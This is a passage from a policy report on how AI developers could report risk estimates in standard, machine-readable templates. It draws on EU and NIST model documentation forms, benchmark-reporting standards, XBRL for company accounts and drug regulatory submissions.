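The EU also has a template for reporting serious incidents that involve models with systemic risk. The Commission issued it in November 2025, again as PDF and Word files, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reported. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, lists nine items that providers must report, including the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the model, the chain of events, the provider's response and a root cause analysis.

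Unlike the Model Documentation Form, the incident rules let the provider add information as it learns more. The provider sends the first seven items in an initial report, updates them every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a complete report within 60 days after that. It can give approximate dates, and it must state what it doesn't yet know. But act legal would have expected a field for the report's status (initial, intermediate or final), which suggests that the template lacks one. Without that field, software could process preliminary information as final.

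### What could carry over to risk figures

A risk template could reuse the identity fields almost unchanged. Because the document has its own version number and date, a developer could revise an estimate without seeming to describe a new model. For models that run on the developer's servers, the template would need a more reliable identifier than a web address.

The form's precision rules would need more adjustment for risk estimates. Two significant figures suit the number of parameters, which a developer can count, but reporting the probability of catastrophe as "0.0013" would imply knowledge that nobody has. Developers could instead give the AI Office a range, such as 0.001 to 0.01, with their reasoning, and give national authorities only the range, rounded to powers of ten. Software should generate the rounded version from the original using a published rule, so that the two are always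 consistent.

A methodology field would be at least as useful for a risk estimate as for a compute figure. It should probably start with a code list, with options such as "expert panel" or "model based on test results", and leave the details to free text. A regulator could then start by comparing estimates that share a method. Estimates that use different methods usually can't be converted with a simple calculation like dividing by the number of tokens.

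The form's size bands for training data show how reporting risk in bands could go wrong. Frontier models clustered in the top size band, and they would probably cluster in the bottom band of a risk scale, since developers tend to describe catastrophic risks as low. If that band were "below 1%", it might hold nearly every model on the market. Bands that each cover a factor of ten, down to about one in a million, would be more likely to distinguish between models.

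A risk template could borrow the incident template's requirement that developers record what they don't know. The two templates could also share a code list of harms. Final incident reports must cover any related patterns the provider has detected, such as data on near misses, so the AI Office could compare a developer's estimate for a type of harm with how often that harm had happened or nearly happened.

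## What do newer templates for models and test results add?

Unlike the EU's Model Documentation Form, the template that Amironesei and Dunietz drafted in July 2026 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a field for risk, but developers can leave it empty. Other researchers have developed standards and databases for reporting how models perform in tests. None of these templates has a field for the probability of harm.

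### The NIST draft

NIST calls the document a "zero draft", a proposal that it will pass to private standards bodies. A US committee would receive it first and could propose it to SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. SC 42's members could change it. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026, and the next revision of the draft may be the final one. Any resulting standard will be voluntary, so its requirements would bind only developers who claim to conform to it.

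The template for models has eight top-level fields, called root fields:

| Root field | What goes in it | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks the model is meant for | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence and terms | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
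| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Methods and data | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Test results and risk analyses | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Policies the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

Documentation must include every required field to conform. Developers should normally fill in the recommended fields too, but documentation can conform without them. Some designations are conditional. For example, the default profile requires a withdrawal date only if the developer has withdrawn the model or plans to.

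Under the base template, a developer could identify its model, skip the other seven fields and still conform. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, had asked NIST for "less prescriptive language" in comments on an earlier outline. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the base template flexible on purpose and put the detail into the default profile, which divides the root fields into subfields. Organisations can use a different profile if the default doesn't suit them.

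If a document contains information that belongs in a field, the developer must put that information, or a reference to it, in that field, which is a stricter rule than the designations suggest. A developer who publishes a risk analysis in a conforming document therefore can't leave it only in the section on training. If the risk field is missing, readers can infer that the document contains no risk analysis, though the developer may have published one elsewhere.

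### An optional place for risk

The default profile has a separate subfield for risk, 6.6, "Risk and Impact Analyses". Amironesei and Dunietz recommend filling it in if someone has publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to this model or a similar one. Most chatbots probably meet that condition already, because people have documented many less-than-catastrophic harms. But the condition depends on past harms, so it is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A model could be the first of its kind to give useful help with a biological weapon, and no past incident would show that.

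Even when the condition holds, a developer can leave the field empty and still conform. The default profile for datasets is stricter, since it requires a risk analysis under almost the same condition.

Developers who fill in field 6.6 should describe the known residual risks, those that remain after any safeguards. But the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters that check a model's output. Two companies could run the same model, one with a strong filter against weapons questions and one with none, and their documentation could be identical except for what each chose to write in field 6.6. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge this difficulty and ask reviewers how to include such components without documenting entire AI systems, for which they consider current practice less mature.

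An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 12792:2025, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, does cover entire systems. It defines the items of information that different groups may need about a system, but it provides a vocabulary rather than a form to fill in. A risk template might use the standard's terms for the parts around a model, so that "filter" or "monitoring" meant the same thing in every report. How the standard and the NIST draft would fit together is still unsettled, because the draft's annex on related ISO/IEC standards is empty.

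The annex meant to hold an example of machine-readable documentation is also empty. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations publish human-readable and machine-readable versions, which may be the same file. Without a schema, one developer could label the risk field `"risk_and_impact_analyses"` and another `"6.6"`, and a program would need separate instructions for each.

### How a profile for risk estimates could work

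The draft's rules for profiles would let a regulator or an industry group turn field 6.6 into a form for risk estimates. Besides adding fields and tightening designations, a profile can specify the format of an answer. An invented profile might divide field 6.6 like this, with one set of entries for each harm on a list:

| Subfield | Designation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Required | A code from the list |
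| Probability | Required if the developer has made an estimate | Lower and upper bounds over twelve months |
| Reason for having no estimate | Required if the probability is empty | A code, with an explanation |
| Evidence | Required | References to test results in field 6.5 |

The profile would also have to make field 6.6 and the root field above it, "Evaluation", mandatory. Making only those two mandatory would achieve little, because developers could fill them with any relevant statement, such as "We judge the risk to be low", and ignore the subfields. The profile's author would therefore have to mark each subfield as required too.

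Under the third row, developers could still decline to give a number, but they would have to explain why, and software could count how often each reason came up. The fourth row uses the draft's option for a field to contain references to other fields, so an official could go from an estimate for biological weapons straight to the test results behind it.

However, anyone can write a profile, so two groups could write incompatible ones. One profile might ask for the probability over a year and another for the probability over the model's whole time in use. Both would be valid because the base template has no rule on probabilities. Developers have to name the profile they claim to conform to, so software could at least keep the two sets of figures apart. A regulator that wanted a single set would have to choose one profile for everyone. Developers could still add their own subfields, much as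 companies can add extensions to their accounts in XBRL.

The draft also covers only documents for the public, and Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to leave out private and proprietary information. A regulator would probably want fuller evidence. One profile could serve both audiences if it marked which subfields were confidential, as the EU form does with its columns for different recipients.

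### What a reader needs to know about a test

An official who followed a reference from an estimate to a test result would need more than the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they also supply examples of good reporting and a three-page template for developers to fill in.

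The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should explain | How it affects a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which threat the test concerns, and what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability | Connects the score to a harm |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers | A short or badly graded test is weak evidence |
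| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and how testers drew out the model's abilities | A half-hearted test understates the danger |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Shows how far the score could be off |
| Baseline | How humans did, or another comparison | Gives the score a meaning outside the test |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreements | Shows how the developer got from scores to a judgement |

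Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests that people grade and those for tests that a model grades, so fewer than 28 apply to most tests. For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum for partial credit and list further elements needed for full credit. The grades cover only the reporting, not the test itself.

A detail like the number of questions belongs in a template because it helps readers judge how much a score could vary by chance. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model could correctly answer 60% of all similar questions, its score on a random 33 of them would fall between about 43% and 77% roughly 95% of the time. An official who knew the length of the test would therefore not read much into a ten-point gain by the next model.

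Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold these from the public but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. That body would then confirm in the report that it has seen them. A structured template could offer "withheld, checked by an outside body" as a permitted answer, separate from an empty field.

### What reports left out in spring 2025

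*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this standard to score OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, then all three authors settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, and the models are now old. The results describe how companies that were already unusually open reported their tests that spring.

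For each test, the researchers counted how many of the applicable criteria the report met at least partially. Thoroughness varied within a report as well as between companies. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a long-answer test on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original report showed only that the model was somewhat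 better than earlier Gemini models.

The virology test also shows that tests with the same name can use different methods. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator with OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, probably because the easier version was no longer hard enough to reveal a difference. A record of the test would need to include the version and answer format as well as the name.

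None of the three reports met seven of the criteria. Most notably, they all lacked:

- an example question from the test;
- full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities;
- a concrete account of what results would have led to a different conclusion.

Reed and colleagues suspect that security and commercial concerns explain some of this, and they suggest publishing one example question with the sensitive parts removed. The third gap matters most for risk estimates, since a reader who doesn't know what would have changed the developer's mind can't tell how much the tests influenced the conclusion. Some companies publish a threshold for each test but don't explain how they combine the results into an overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and they ask only for indicative conditions that developers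 can revise later.

### Test results as data

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a schema that stores test results as data, whereas a reader has to score prose reports by hand. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings they used and how they calculated the score. It can also include the model's answer to every question. About 150 researchers gave feedback on the design.

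*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, presents software that combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and facts about models, then displays what is missing. The software first has to work out which records belong together, because sources may call one model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It does the same for tests, so someone who reads, for example, that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace the figure to a subset of questions called MATH-500 and to the scoring rule.

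Officials and researchers can read the same record in different forms. If nobody documented how a model was prompted, a researcher sees the names of the missing settings, while an official sees a plain sentence saying so. Both views come from one set of data, so they can't contradict each other the way two separately written documents can.

The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and most results come with very little context. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting from a minimal list needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, the list includes only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. If testers set that maximum too low, the model may be cut off before it reaches a solution and look less capable than it is.

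Developers reported these settings less often than outside testers did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had published results, outside testers reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers reported none.

These percentages measure only what is public. Developers choose a maximum answer length or accept a default whenever they run a test, so they could often supply the missing values from their own logs. The project has converters that turn the output of three widely used testing tools into standard records. A regulator that required such records would mostly be asking developers to export information they already have.

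Outside checks of the scores are rare, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of those cases their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for a test with 30 questions as for one with 3,000. But if developers' scores are used in risk estimates, a regulator would want to know when somebody else got a different score on the same test.

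### From a score to a probability

Benchmarks measure a model working alone, but harm usually depends on what a person can do with its help. Uplift studies measure this more directly by comparing people who use a model with people who have only existing tools, such as web search. The first version of STREAM does not cover these studies. NIST has been drafting guidance on both kinds of test. It took comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026. On 24 November it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for *Super intelligence*, the title of NIST's page on its AI work.

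Even a good uplift study does not produce a probability of catastrophe. Suppose two developers get identical results from the same study, in which novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a dangerous procedure as novices without it. One developer estimates a 0.1% chance of a mass-casualty attack within a year, and the other estimates 1%. Both estimates could be reasonable if the developers assume different things about how many people would attempt an attack, or how often safeguards would stop them. Readers could not see those assumptions in the test results, even if the results were perfectly standardised.

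The existing templates don't require this step. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to connect their conclusions about a model's abilities or risk to the evidence, but would accept "low risk" as a conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* labels benchmarks with risks, so a reader can see a score next to the name of a danger but not how likely the danger is. Under the NIST draft, developers can cite test results in the risk analysis without explaining how the analysis follows from them.

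Developers could already use these templates to build much of the missing link between risk estimates and test results. A developer who estimates a risk at 0.1% to 1% could cite specific test records and state what result would have raised the estimate, such as a score above 60% on a named version of the virology test. If the developer's next model scored 65%, a regulator could check whether the estimate had gone up and, if not, ask why.

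## How does XBRL make company accounts comparable, and where does it fall short?

The AI templates are too new to show whether standard records make reported figures comparable, but standard formats for company accounts have been in use for longer. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format that attaches a machine-readable label, or tag, to each figure in a company's accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted rules in 2009 that made XBRL compulsory for financial statements (SEC, *Semi-Annual Report to Congress*, 2026). More than 130 regulators now use the format, according to Theis (2026), a software executive who helps to develop it.

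### One figure taken apart

Coca-Cola's balance sheet for the end of 2023 gives its total assets as 97,703, in a table where all amounts are in millions of dollars. In XBRL, this figure becomes a record called a fact. XBRL International's *Making data AI-ready with XBRL* (2025), from the body that maintains the standard, explains that each fact links to a concept and comes with its units, dimensions and precision. For Coca-Cola's assets, the record looks roughly like this:

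| Part of the fact | Entry | What a reader might otherwise get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | "Assets", from the standard US dictionary | All assets, or only those the company can soon turn into cash? |
| Entity | Coca-Cola's SEC identification number | The parent company, or one of its bottlers? |
| Period | 31 December 2023 | This year's figure, or last year's? |
| Unit | US dollars | Dollars or euros? |
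| Value | 97703000000 | Thousands, millions or billions? |
| Precision | Rounded to the nearest million | Are the last six zeros exact? |
| Dimensions | None | The whole company, or one region? |

Without the unit and scale, a reader could not tell that 97,703 means $97,703 million. The period matters just as much. Coca-Cola's assets were $92,763 million at the end of 2022, so a reader with both figures but no dates could not tell whether the company's assets had grown by 5.3% or shrunk by 5.1%.

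The period also determines which figures a reader can combine. Return on assets is a year's profit divided by the average of the assets at the start and end of that year. Someone who used one quarter's profit by mistake would get roughly a quarter of the true return. FinLLM Leaderboard's *XBRL Analytics*, which documents how language models fail at financial tasks, gives the example of calculating this return for Coca-Cola, whose average assets were $95,233 million. Although the figures were labelled, the model it describes chose the wrong context, which is the part of the record that holds the company, the period and any dimensions.

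### A dictionary with yearly editions

The concept "Assets" gets its meaning from a taxonomy, a published dictionary of reportable concepts and the relations between them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, also publishes the taxonomy for those rules. Each entry has a name and a definition, and most cite the accounting rule they are based on. An entry shows whether the concept is measured on one date, like assets, or over a period, like profit. Software can use the relations between entries to determine which amounts should add up to which totals.

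Accounting rules change, so the FASB publishes a new edition of its taxonomy every year. The 2026 edition covers standards the FASB issued in 2025 before 1 December, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB publishes its taxonomies for 2026*. The FASB also retires concepts when new rules replace old ones, as the SEC explained in *FASB Technical and Other Improvements for 2024 U.S. GAAP Taxonomy* (2023). Each concept's full name includes the edition's year, so a program can look up the definition that applied when the company filed its accounts.

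The dictionary can lag behind the rules. The FASB finished one set of amendments after 1 December 2025, too late for the 2026 edition. XBRL International's *FASB updates development taxonomy for codification improvements* (2026) explains that companies adopting the amendments can meanwhile base extensions on the FASB's published draft concepts. Several companies can then use the same draft definition instead of each inventing its own.

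At first, companies prepared a web page for people and a separate tagged copy for software, and they could correct a figure in one and forget the other. In 2018 the SEC adopted rules to phase in Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the web page. A person sees "97,703" and a program reads the whole record from the same file.

Inline XBRL can still produce mismatches. When a report prints a figure in millions, the figure's tag must set the multiplier to a million. If the preparer enters a thousand instead, people see the right figure, but software reads one that is a thousand times too small.

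### What reduced the errors

Early filings contained many mistakes, even though the companies had professional accountants. Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010), in *Does it add up?*, checked the arithmetic in the first filings by the 400 large companies that had to start before the others. A quarter of the filings contained a total that did not match the sum of its parts. Most of these errors came from confusion about plus and minus signs. A company might print a $50 million cost as −50 because it subtracts the cost from revenue, while the taxonomy requires a positive number for any item it defines as a cost.

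The data firm Calcbench later found wrong signs in about half of all filings and wrong scales in 8% to 12%, according to *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*. These errors arose when companies converted their accounts into data, so the printed accounts could still be correct.

The clearest improvement followed the release of free validation rules. XBRL US, a non-profit that supports the format in the United States, set up a committee in 2015 to write them. XBRL US's *Check your work* describes three layers of checks that software runs in order: whether the file follows the XBRL specification, whether the SEC's system will accept it, and whether its contents are plausible. The committee's rules belong to the last layer and flag negative values for concepts that cannot be negative, conflicting dates, and concepts that the FASB has retired.

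Nitchman (2016) reported in *DQC Validation Rules Improve Accuracy* that errors of the kinds the first DQC rules covered fell by 64% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016. They fell by 70% among large companies and 60% among smaller ones. The rules checked more than 1.9 million data points in the first quarter of 2016, according to the CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016).

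This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so companies might have improved without the rules. But XBRL US counted many negative-value errors in the first quarters of 2014 and 2015, and far fewer in the first quarters of 2016 and 2017. Such a sudden drop fits the introduction of the rules better than gradual learning.

Error counts also depend on which rules are applied. XBRL US recorded an apparent rise in errors in 2017 because it had added rules. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports that around 2020, 34% of the most recent SEC filings had at least one error. That figure is hard to interpret because companies faced more checks by then than in 2016, and many of the errors were minor ones among thousands of facts.

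The SEC has since built many of the rules into its own filing system (XBRL US, 2025), but mistakes continue. *XBRL Errors* (Morrison, 2025) relays an SEC staff reminder about scaling errors in public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. SEC staff have also found companies labelling current figures with dates from an earlier filing, according to XBRL International's *SEC staff flag dating woes*. A check of the format alone would accept last year's date because it is still a valid date.

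Most of these errors may do little harm. Foshag (2025) examined annual reports that broke the validation rules and found no evidence that the errors widened the gap between better and worse informed investors or made share prices reflect information less efficiently. Foshag's main explanation is that the errors rarely did much to reduce the precision of the information that matters to investors. For a regulator, the number of rule violations is therefore a poor measure of how misleading the data could be.

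### Why extensions are both needed and harmful

Under SEC rules, a company must create its own concept, called an extension, "if and only if" the standard taxonomy has no appropriate one. Suppose a company earns most of its money by storing other firms' carbon dioxide underground, and the taxonomy has no concept for that income. If the company had to file it under "other revenue", software would group it with unrelated income from thousands of companies. An extension keeps the figure accurate, but if a rival creates its own under another name, software will treat the same kind of income as two different kinds.

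The SEC acknowledges this problem in *U.S. GAAP* (2024), its staff's analysis of extensions in annual reports. Extensions made up about 20% of the tags for line items in financial statements in 2014 and 19% in 2016, according to Compliance Week, and 18% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, according to XBRL US (2025). The SEC changed what it counted, leaving out text entries in some years, so small changes in the share mean little. But after a decade of yearly updates to the taxonomy, companies still defined about one in six of these tags themselves.

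Some of those extensions are avoidable. The SEC (2024) found companies creating their own concepts for expected losses on loans that they had promised but not yet paid out, although the taxonomy already had one. An earlier SEC analysis, *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates*, found that smaller companies made up 96% of those that had created more than half of their line-item tags themselves. The staff suspected that the companies' filing software was partly to blame. An extension can therefore mean that a company is unusual, or only that it missed a suitable tag in the taxonomy.

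The problem is worse in the notes to the accounts, where companies explain the details behind the main figures. Among companies that file in the United States under international accounting standards, extensions made up 19% of tags in the main statements in 2019, but 42% in the statements and notes combined, according to SEC figures reported by XBRL US (2020). A risk report would probably resemble the notes more than the balance sheet, because the details of threats and safeguards differ between developers.

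### Did the accounts become more comparable?

*Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) found that companies' financial statements became less comparable in the first years after the mandate. In those years, companies that used more extensions had less comparable statements. This fits the worry about extensions but doesn't prove that they caused the fall, because a company with an unusual business would need more extensions and be hard to compare with others in any format.

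Dhole and colleagues also found that comparability fell for selling, general and administrative expense, a broad category that leaves companies a lot of room for judgement. It did not change for depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment. This matters for AI because estimating risk involves far more judgement than reporting either expense.

*Impact of XBRL on financial statement structural comparability* found the opposite, that comparability improved after the mandate, but it measured the structure of the statements. Both findings could be true if companies arranged their accounts more alike while the amounts under the same headings became harder to compare. The decline in comparability that Dhole and colleagues found also came in the early years, when companies were still learning the format and making many errors.

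Tagging changed what companies disclosed as well as how they labelled it, even though the rules did not require any new disclosure. The SEC phased in the rules, so *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) could compare companies that had to tag every number in their notes with similar companies that did not yet have to. Once companies had to tag these numbers, they put more of them in their notes, compared with the companies that were still exempt. Two other methods gave the same result.

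Blankespoor's explanation is that investors and officials used to miss much of the detail in notes, which mix text and figures in many layouts. When software makes that detail easy to find, a company gains more by providing it and runs a greater risk by leaving it out. The pattern across different kinds of notes suggests that companies responded to both regulators and other readers. An AI template might likewise prompt developers to publish more numbers than it requires. Blankespoor's study measured only the quantity of numbers, though, and publishing more of them would not necessarily make them more accurate.

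Researchers have also studied whether the mandate helped investors. In *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions*, Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2017) found that after companies adopted XBRL, small investment institutions caught up somewhat with large ones in how strongly and how quickly they traded on annual reports. The SEC staff's 2026 report cites this study along with others that found insiders had less of an advantage and share prices reflected more information about each company.

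The report also lists contrary findings. In the first year, for example, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had adopted XBRL, perhaps because traders feared better-equipped investors would benefit first. On balance, the evidence suggests XBRL made accounts easier to read, and that this eventually helped many investors. The evidence that it made the underlying amounts more comparable is much weaker.

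### Do language models make tags unnecessary?

Some companies and their representatives now want to abolish tagging. CoreFiling, which sells tagging software, has collected their arguments against the European rules. Deutsches Aktieninstitut, a German association for listed companies, argues that tagging is complex and creates legal uncertainty, and that AI tools can now extract and interpret the same data from PDFs. The German auditors' institute proposes testing whether the tools are good enough before dropping the requirement. The logistics group DHL wants to end "outdated" tagging.

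The largest test of this argument among those that defenders of XBRL cite comes from four accounting and finance researchers. Markelevich (2025), one of them, describes how they drew 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 at random and asked a language model for 26 figures. They supplied the same information as plain text, as a web page or as XBRL data, and counted the wrong answers:

| | Plain text | Web page | XBRL |
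|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Errors on figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors, such as thousands for millions | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, cites a later version of the study in which the overall AI error rate was 18.24% with plain text and 9.19% with XBRL. Most of that difference comes from scale errors, which almost disappear with XBRL because companies must enter amounts in full dollars, while a printed table may have "in millions" in small type at the top. Printing full amounts in the table might therefore provide much of the benefit without any tags.

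Even with XBRL data, the model got about one answer in eleven wrong. The researchers also tested a newer version of Google's Gemini, which made more mistakes in some areas, especially with web pages. Language models have kept improving, so these error rates may already be out of date and are a weak basis for a permanent rule in either direction.

Working out what a figure means is harder. XBRL International describes a test called FinTagging, in which the best models linked figures to the correct concept in the full US taxonomy only 17% of the time. The models were choosing tags, which is the company's job, and a reader who only wants total assets doesn't need to search the whole taxonomy. Still, if two readers' software chose different concepts for the same figure, they would end up with different data.

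CoreFiling replies to the critics that a tag is the company's own declaration of what a number means. If a company writes only "net debt: 400", one reader may count its leases as debt and another may leave them out, and the company can tell either of them that they misunderstood. If it tags the figure with a defined concept, it commits itself to one meaning. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, and it holds even though CoreFiling has a commercial interest in tagging.

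A better language model also cannot recover a definition or time period that the author left out. It can at best guess, and the guess would come from the reader's analysis rather than from the company.

This is a stronger argument for compulsory fields than for tags. A regulator could require a plain PDF form with a box for the period and have a language model copy the answers into a database. Tags still let software catch an incomplete filing before the regulator accepts it, when the company can easily fix it. They also avoid a copying step that can introduce errors.

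The SEC may soon collect less tagged data, for reasons unrelated to language models. In 2026 it asked whether to exempt the smallest companies from XBRL, and XBRL US objected (XBRL International, *XBRL US warns against rolling back digital disclosure*, 2026). The SEC also proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter (XBRL International, *SEC proposes option for semi annual reporting*). Companies that chose this would file one tagged interim report a year instead of three, and the SEC accepts that this might reduce the benefits of tagging.

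XBRL's format also needs work. Theis (2026), in an article on adapting XBRL to AI, explains that programs currently have to infer how the data fits together from the way the taxonomy presents it. A planned new specification would declare the structure directly and store it in a simpler file format. An AI template could build on that specification and avoid XBRL's older technical complications.

### What carries over to risk estimates

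The structure of an XBRL fact carries over to AI risk estimates almost unchanged. A probability needs a defined harm, a model, a period and a range, just as 97,703 needs a concept, a company, a date and a unit. Developers could use dimensions for estimates that vary with conditions, such as the probability of the same harm with and without safeguards active, and software would not treat the two figures as conflicting. Inline tags would let a developer keep its prose argument around the number, so officials could read the reasoning and sort the estimates from one file.

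Validation rules also carry over to AI risk reports, though there would be fewer of them, because most risk estimates have nothing like a balance sheet's totals, which must match. Some logical checks still apply. The chance that a harm happens at least once within two years can't be lower than the chance within one year under the same conditions. The chance of an attack that kills more than 5,000 people can't exceed the chance of one that kills more than 50. As with XBRL, developers should be able to run these checks for free before submitting.

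AI risk reports would need extensions at least as much as company accounts do, because new models bring dangers that no list anticipated. The regulator could require each extension to name the closest standard field and explain why it did not fit. It could then publish how often developers used extensions and turn the common ones into standard fields in the next edition. A developer could still use an extension to avoid an unflattering comparison, but officials would at least see it.

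The accounting behind XBRL does not carry over to AI risk reporting. When a company tags a figure as "Assets", it has already followed rules about what counts as an asset and how to value it. US companies had such rules long before XBRL, and the taxonomy only refers to them. The FASB publishes a separate taxonomy for items whose measurement its accounting standards don't specify, but these items also rely on outside rules. According to Deloitte's *SEC Approves 2026 FASB Taxonomies*, they include information such as the financial schedules that the SEC requires.

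AI developers have no equivalent rules for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody has settled how many potential attackers to assume, how much weight to give a laboratory test, or how to combine estimates from experts who disagree. In a taxonomy, the entry for an accounting concept refers to a rule for measuring the amount. A taxonomy could also define "probability of a cyberattack causing over $1 billion of damage within twelve months, with all safeguards active", but there would be no rule for that entry to refer to.

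## What do standardised drug submissions show?

Drug companies have to persuade a regulator that a product is acceptably safe, using evidence they gathered themselves. This makes them a better comparison for AI developers than companies filing accounts. Regulators have standardised much of this evidence and have learned which rules drug companies follow and which they ignore.

### The layers of an application

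A company that wants to sell a new drug arranges its application in a fixed order called the Common Technical Document. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry groups, agreed on the order so that companies could reuse most of an application in several countries.

| Module | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Forms, labelling and other documents specific to one region |
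| 2 | Summaries of Modules 3 to 5 |
| 3 | How the company makes the drug and checks its quality |
| 4 | Studies in animals and in the laboratory |
| 5 | Studies in people |

A reviewer in any participating country can look for the animal studies in Module 4. At this level, the structure is only a set of headings and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

The electronic version, the eCTD, also records how an application changes. A company sends its application as a numbered series of submissions, often over years, and marks each file as new or as a change to an earlier one. A reviewer can open the current report of a study and find the report it replaced. This works only if the numbering is reliable. *Study Data Rejections in eCTD Submissions* (Crandall, 2024) lists duplicate submission numbers among the main reasons the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected submissions in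 2023.

Version 4.0 of the eCTD can record that one document replaces several, or that several replace one, and it lets companies reuse documents. The FDA (2024) tested these functions in a pilot. Adoption has been slow. ICH approved version 4.0 in December 2015, and the FDA started to accept new applications in it in September 2024, according to FDA's *eCTD Submission Standards for eCTD v4.0 and Regional M1*. RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the version will become compulsory in 2027 for drugs that the EU authorises centrally, and by 2029 at the FDA. If an AI template also took fourteen years to go from approval to compulsory use, the models it was designed to describe would no longer be in use.

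The trial data behind the documents are submitted in formats from CDISC, a non-profit standards body. One CDISC standard, SDTM, sets the tables and column names for what trial staff recorded about each patient. Another, ADaM, covers the datasets that statisticians derive from those tables. A file called define.xml explains what each column means.

### How a headache becomes a percentage

An invented patient in an invented trial shows how the layers connect:

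| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Patient speaks to a nurse | "My head's been pounding since yesterday" |
| Trial doctor fills in a form | "Pounding headache", began 2 March, moderate, not serious |
| Coder picks a standard term | Headache |
| SDTM table | One row with the patient's number, the doctor's words, the standard term, the date and the severity |
| ADaM dataset | The same event, plus two facts: the patient was taking the drug, and the headache began after the first dose |
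| Summary table | Headache: 24 of 200 patients on the drug (12%), 14 of 200 on placebo (7%) |

The standard term comes from MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms that ICH developed for regulators and companies. It has five levels. The coder picks the lowest-level term closest to the doctor's words, and the dictionary links it to a "preferred term", here "Headache". Two levels of grouping then connect the preferred term to a broad class, here "Nervous system disorders". Without the dictionary, "pounding headache", "head pain" and "sore head" might appear as three rows in the summary table, each with one patient.

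Coding takes judgement. One coder might file "bad headache with nausea" under headache and another under migraine, which is a separate preferred term. A company could make a side effect look rarer by spreading similar events over several terms. But the FDA receives the rows as well as the percentages, so a reviewer can combine headaches with migraines and recount the patients.

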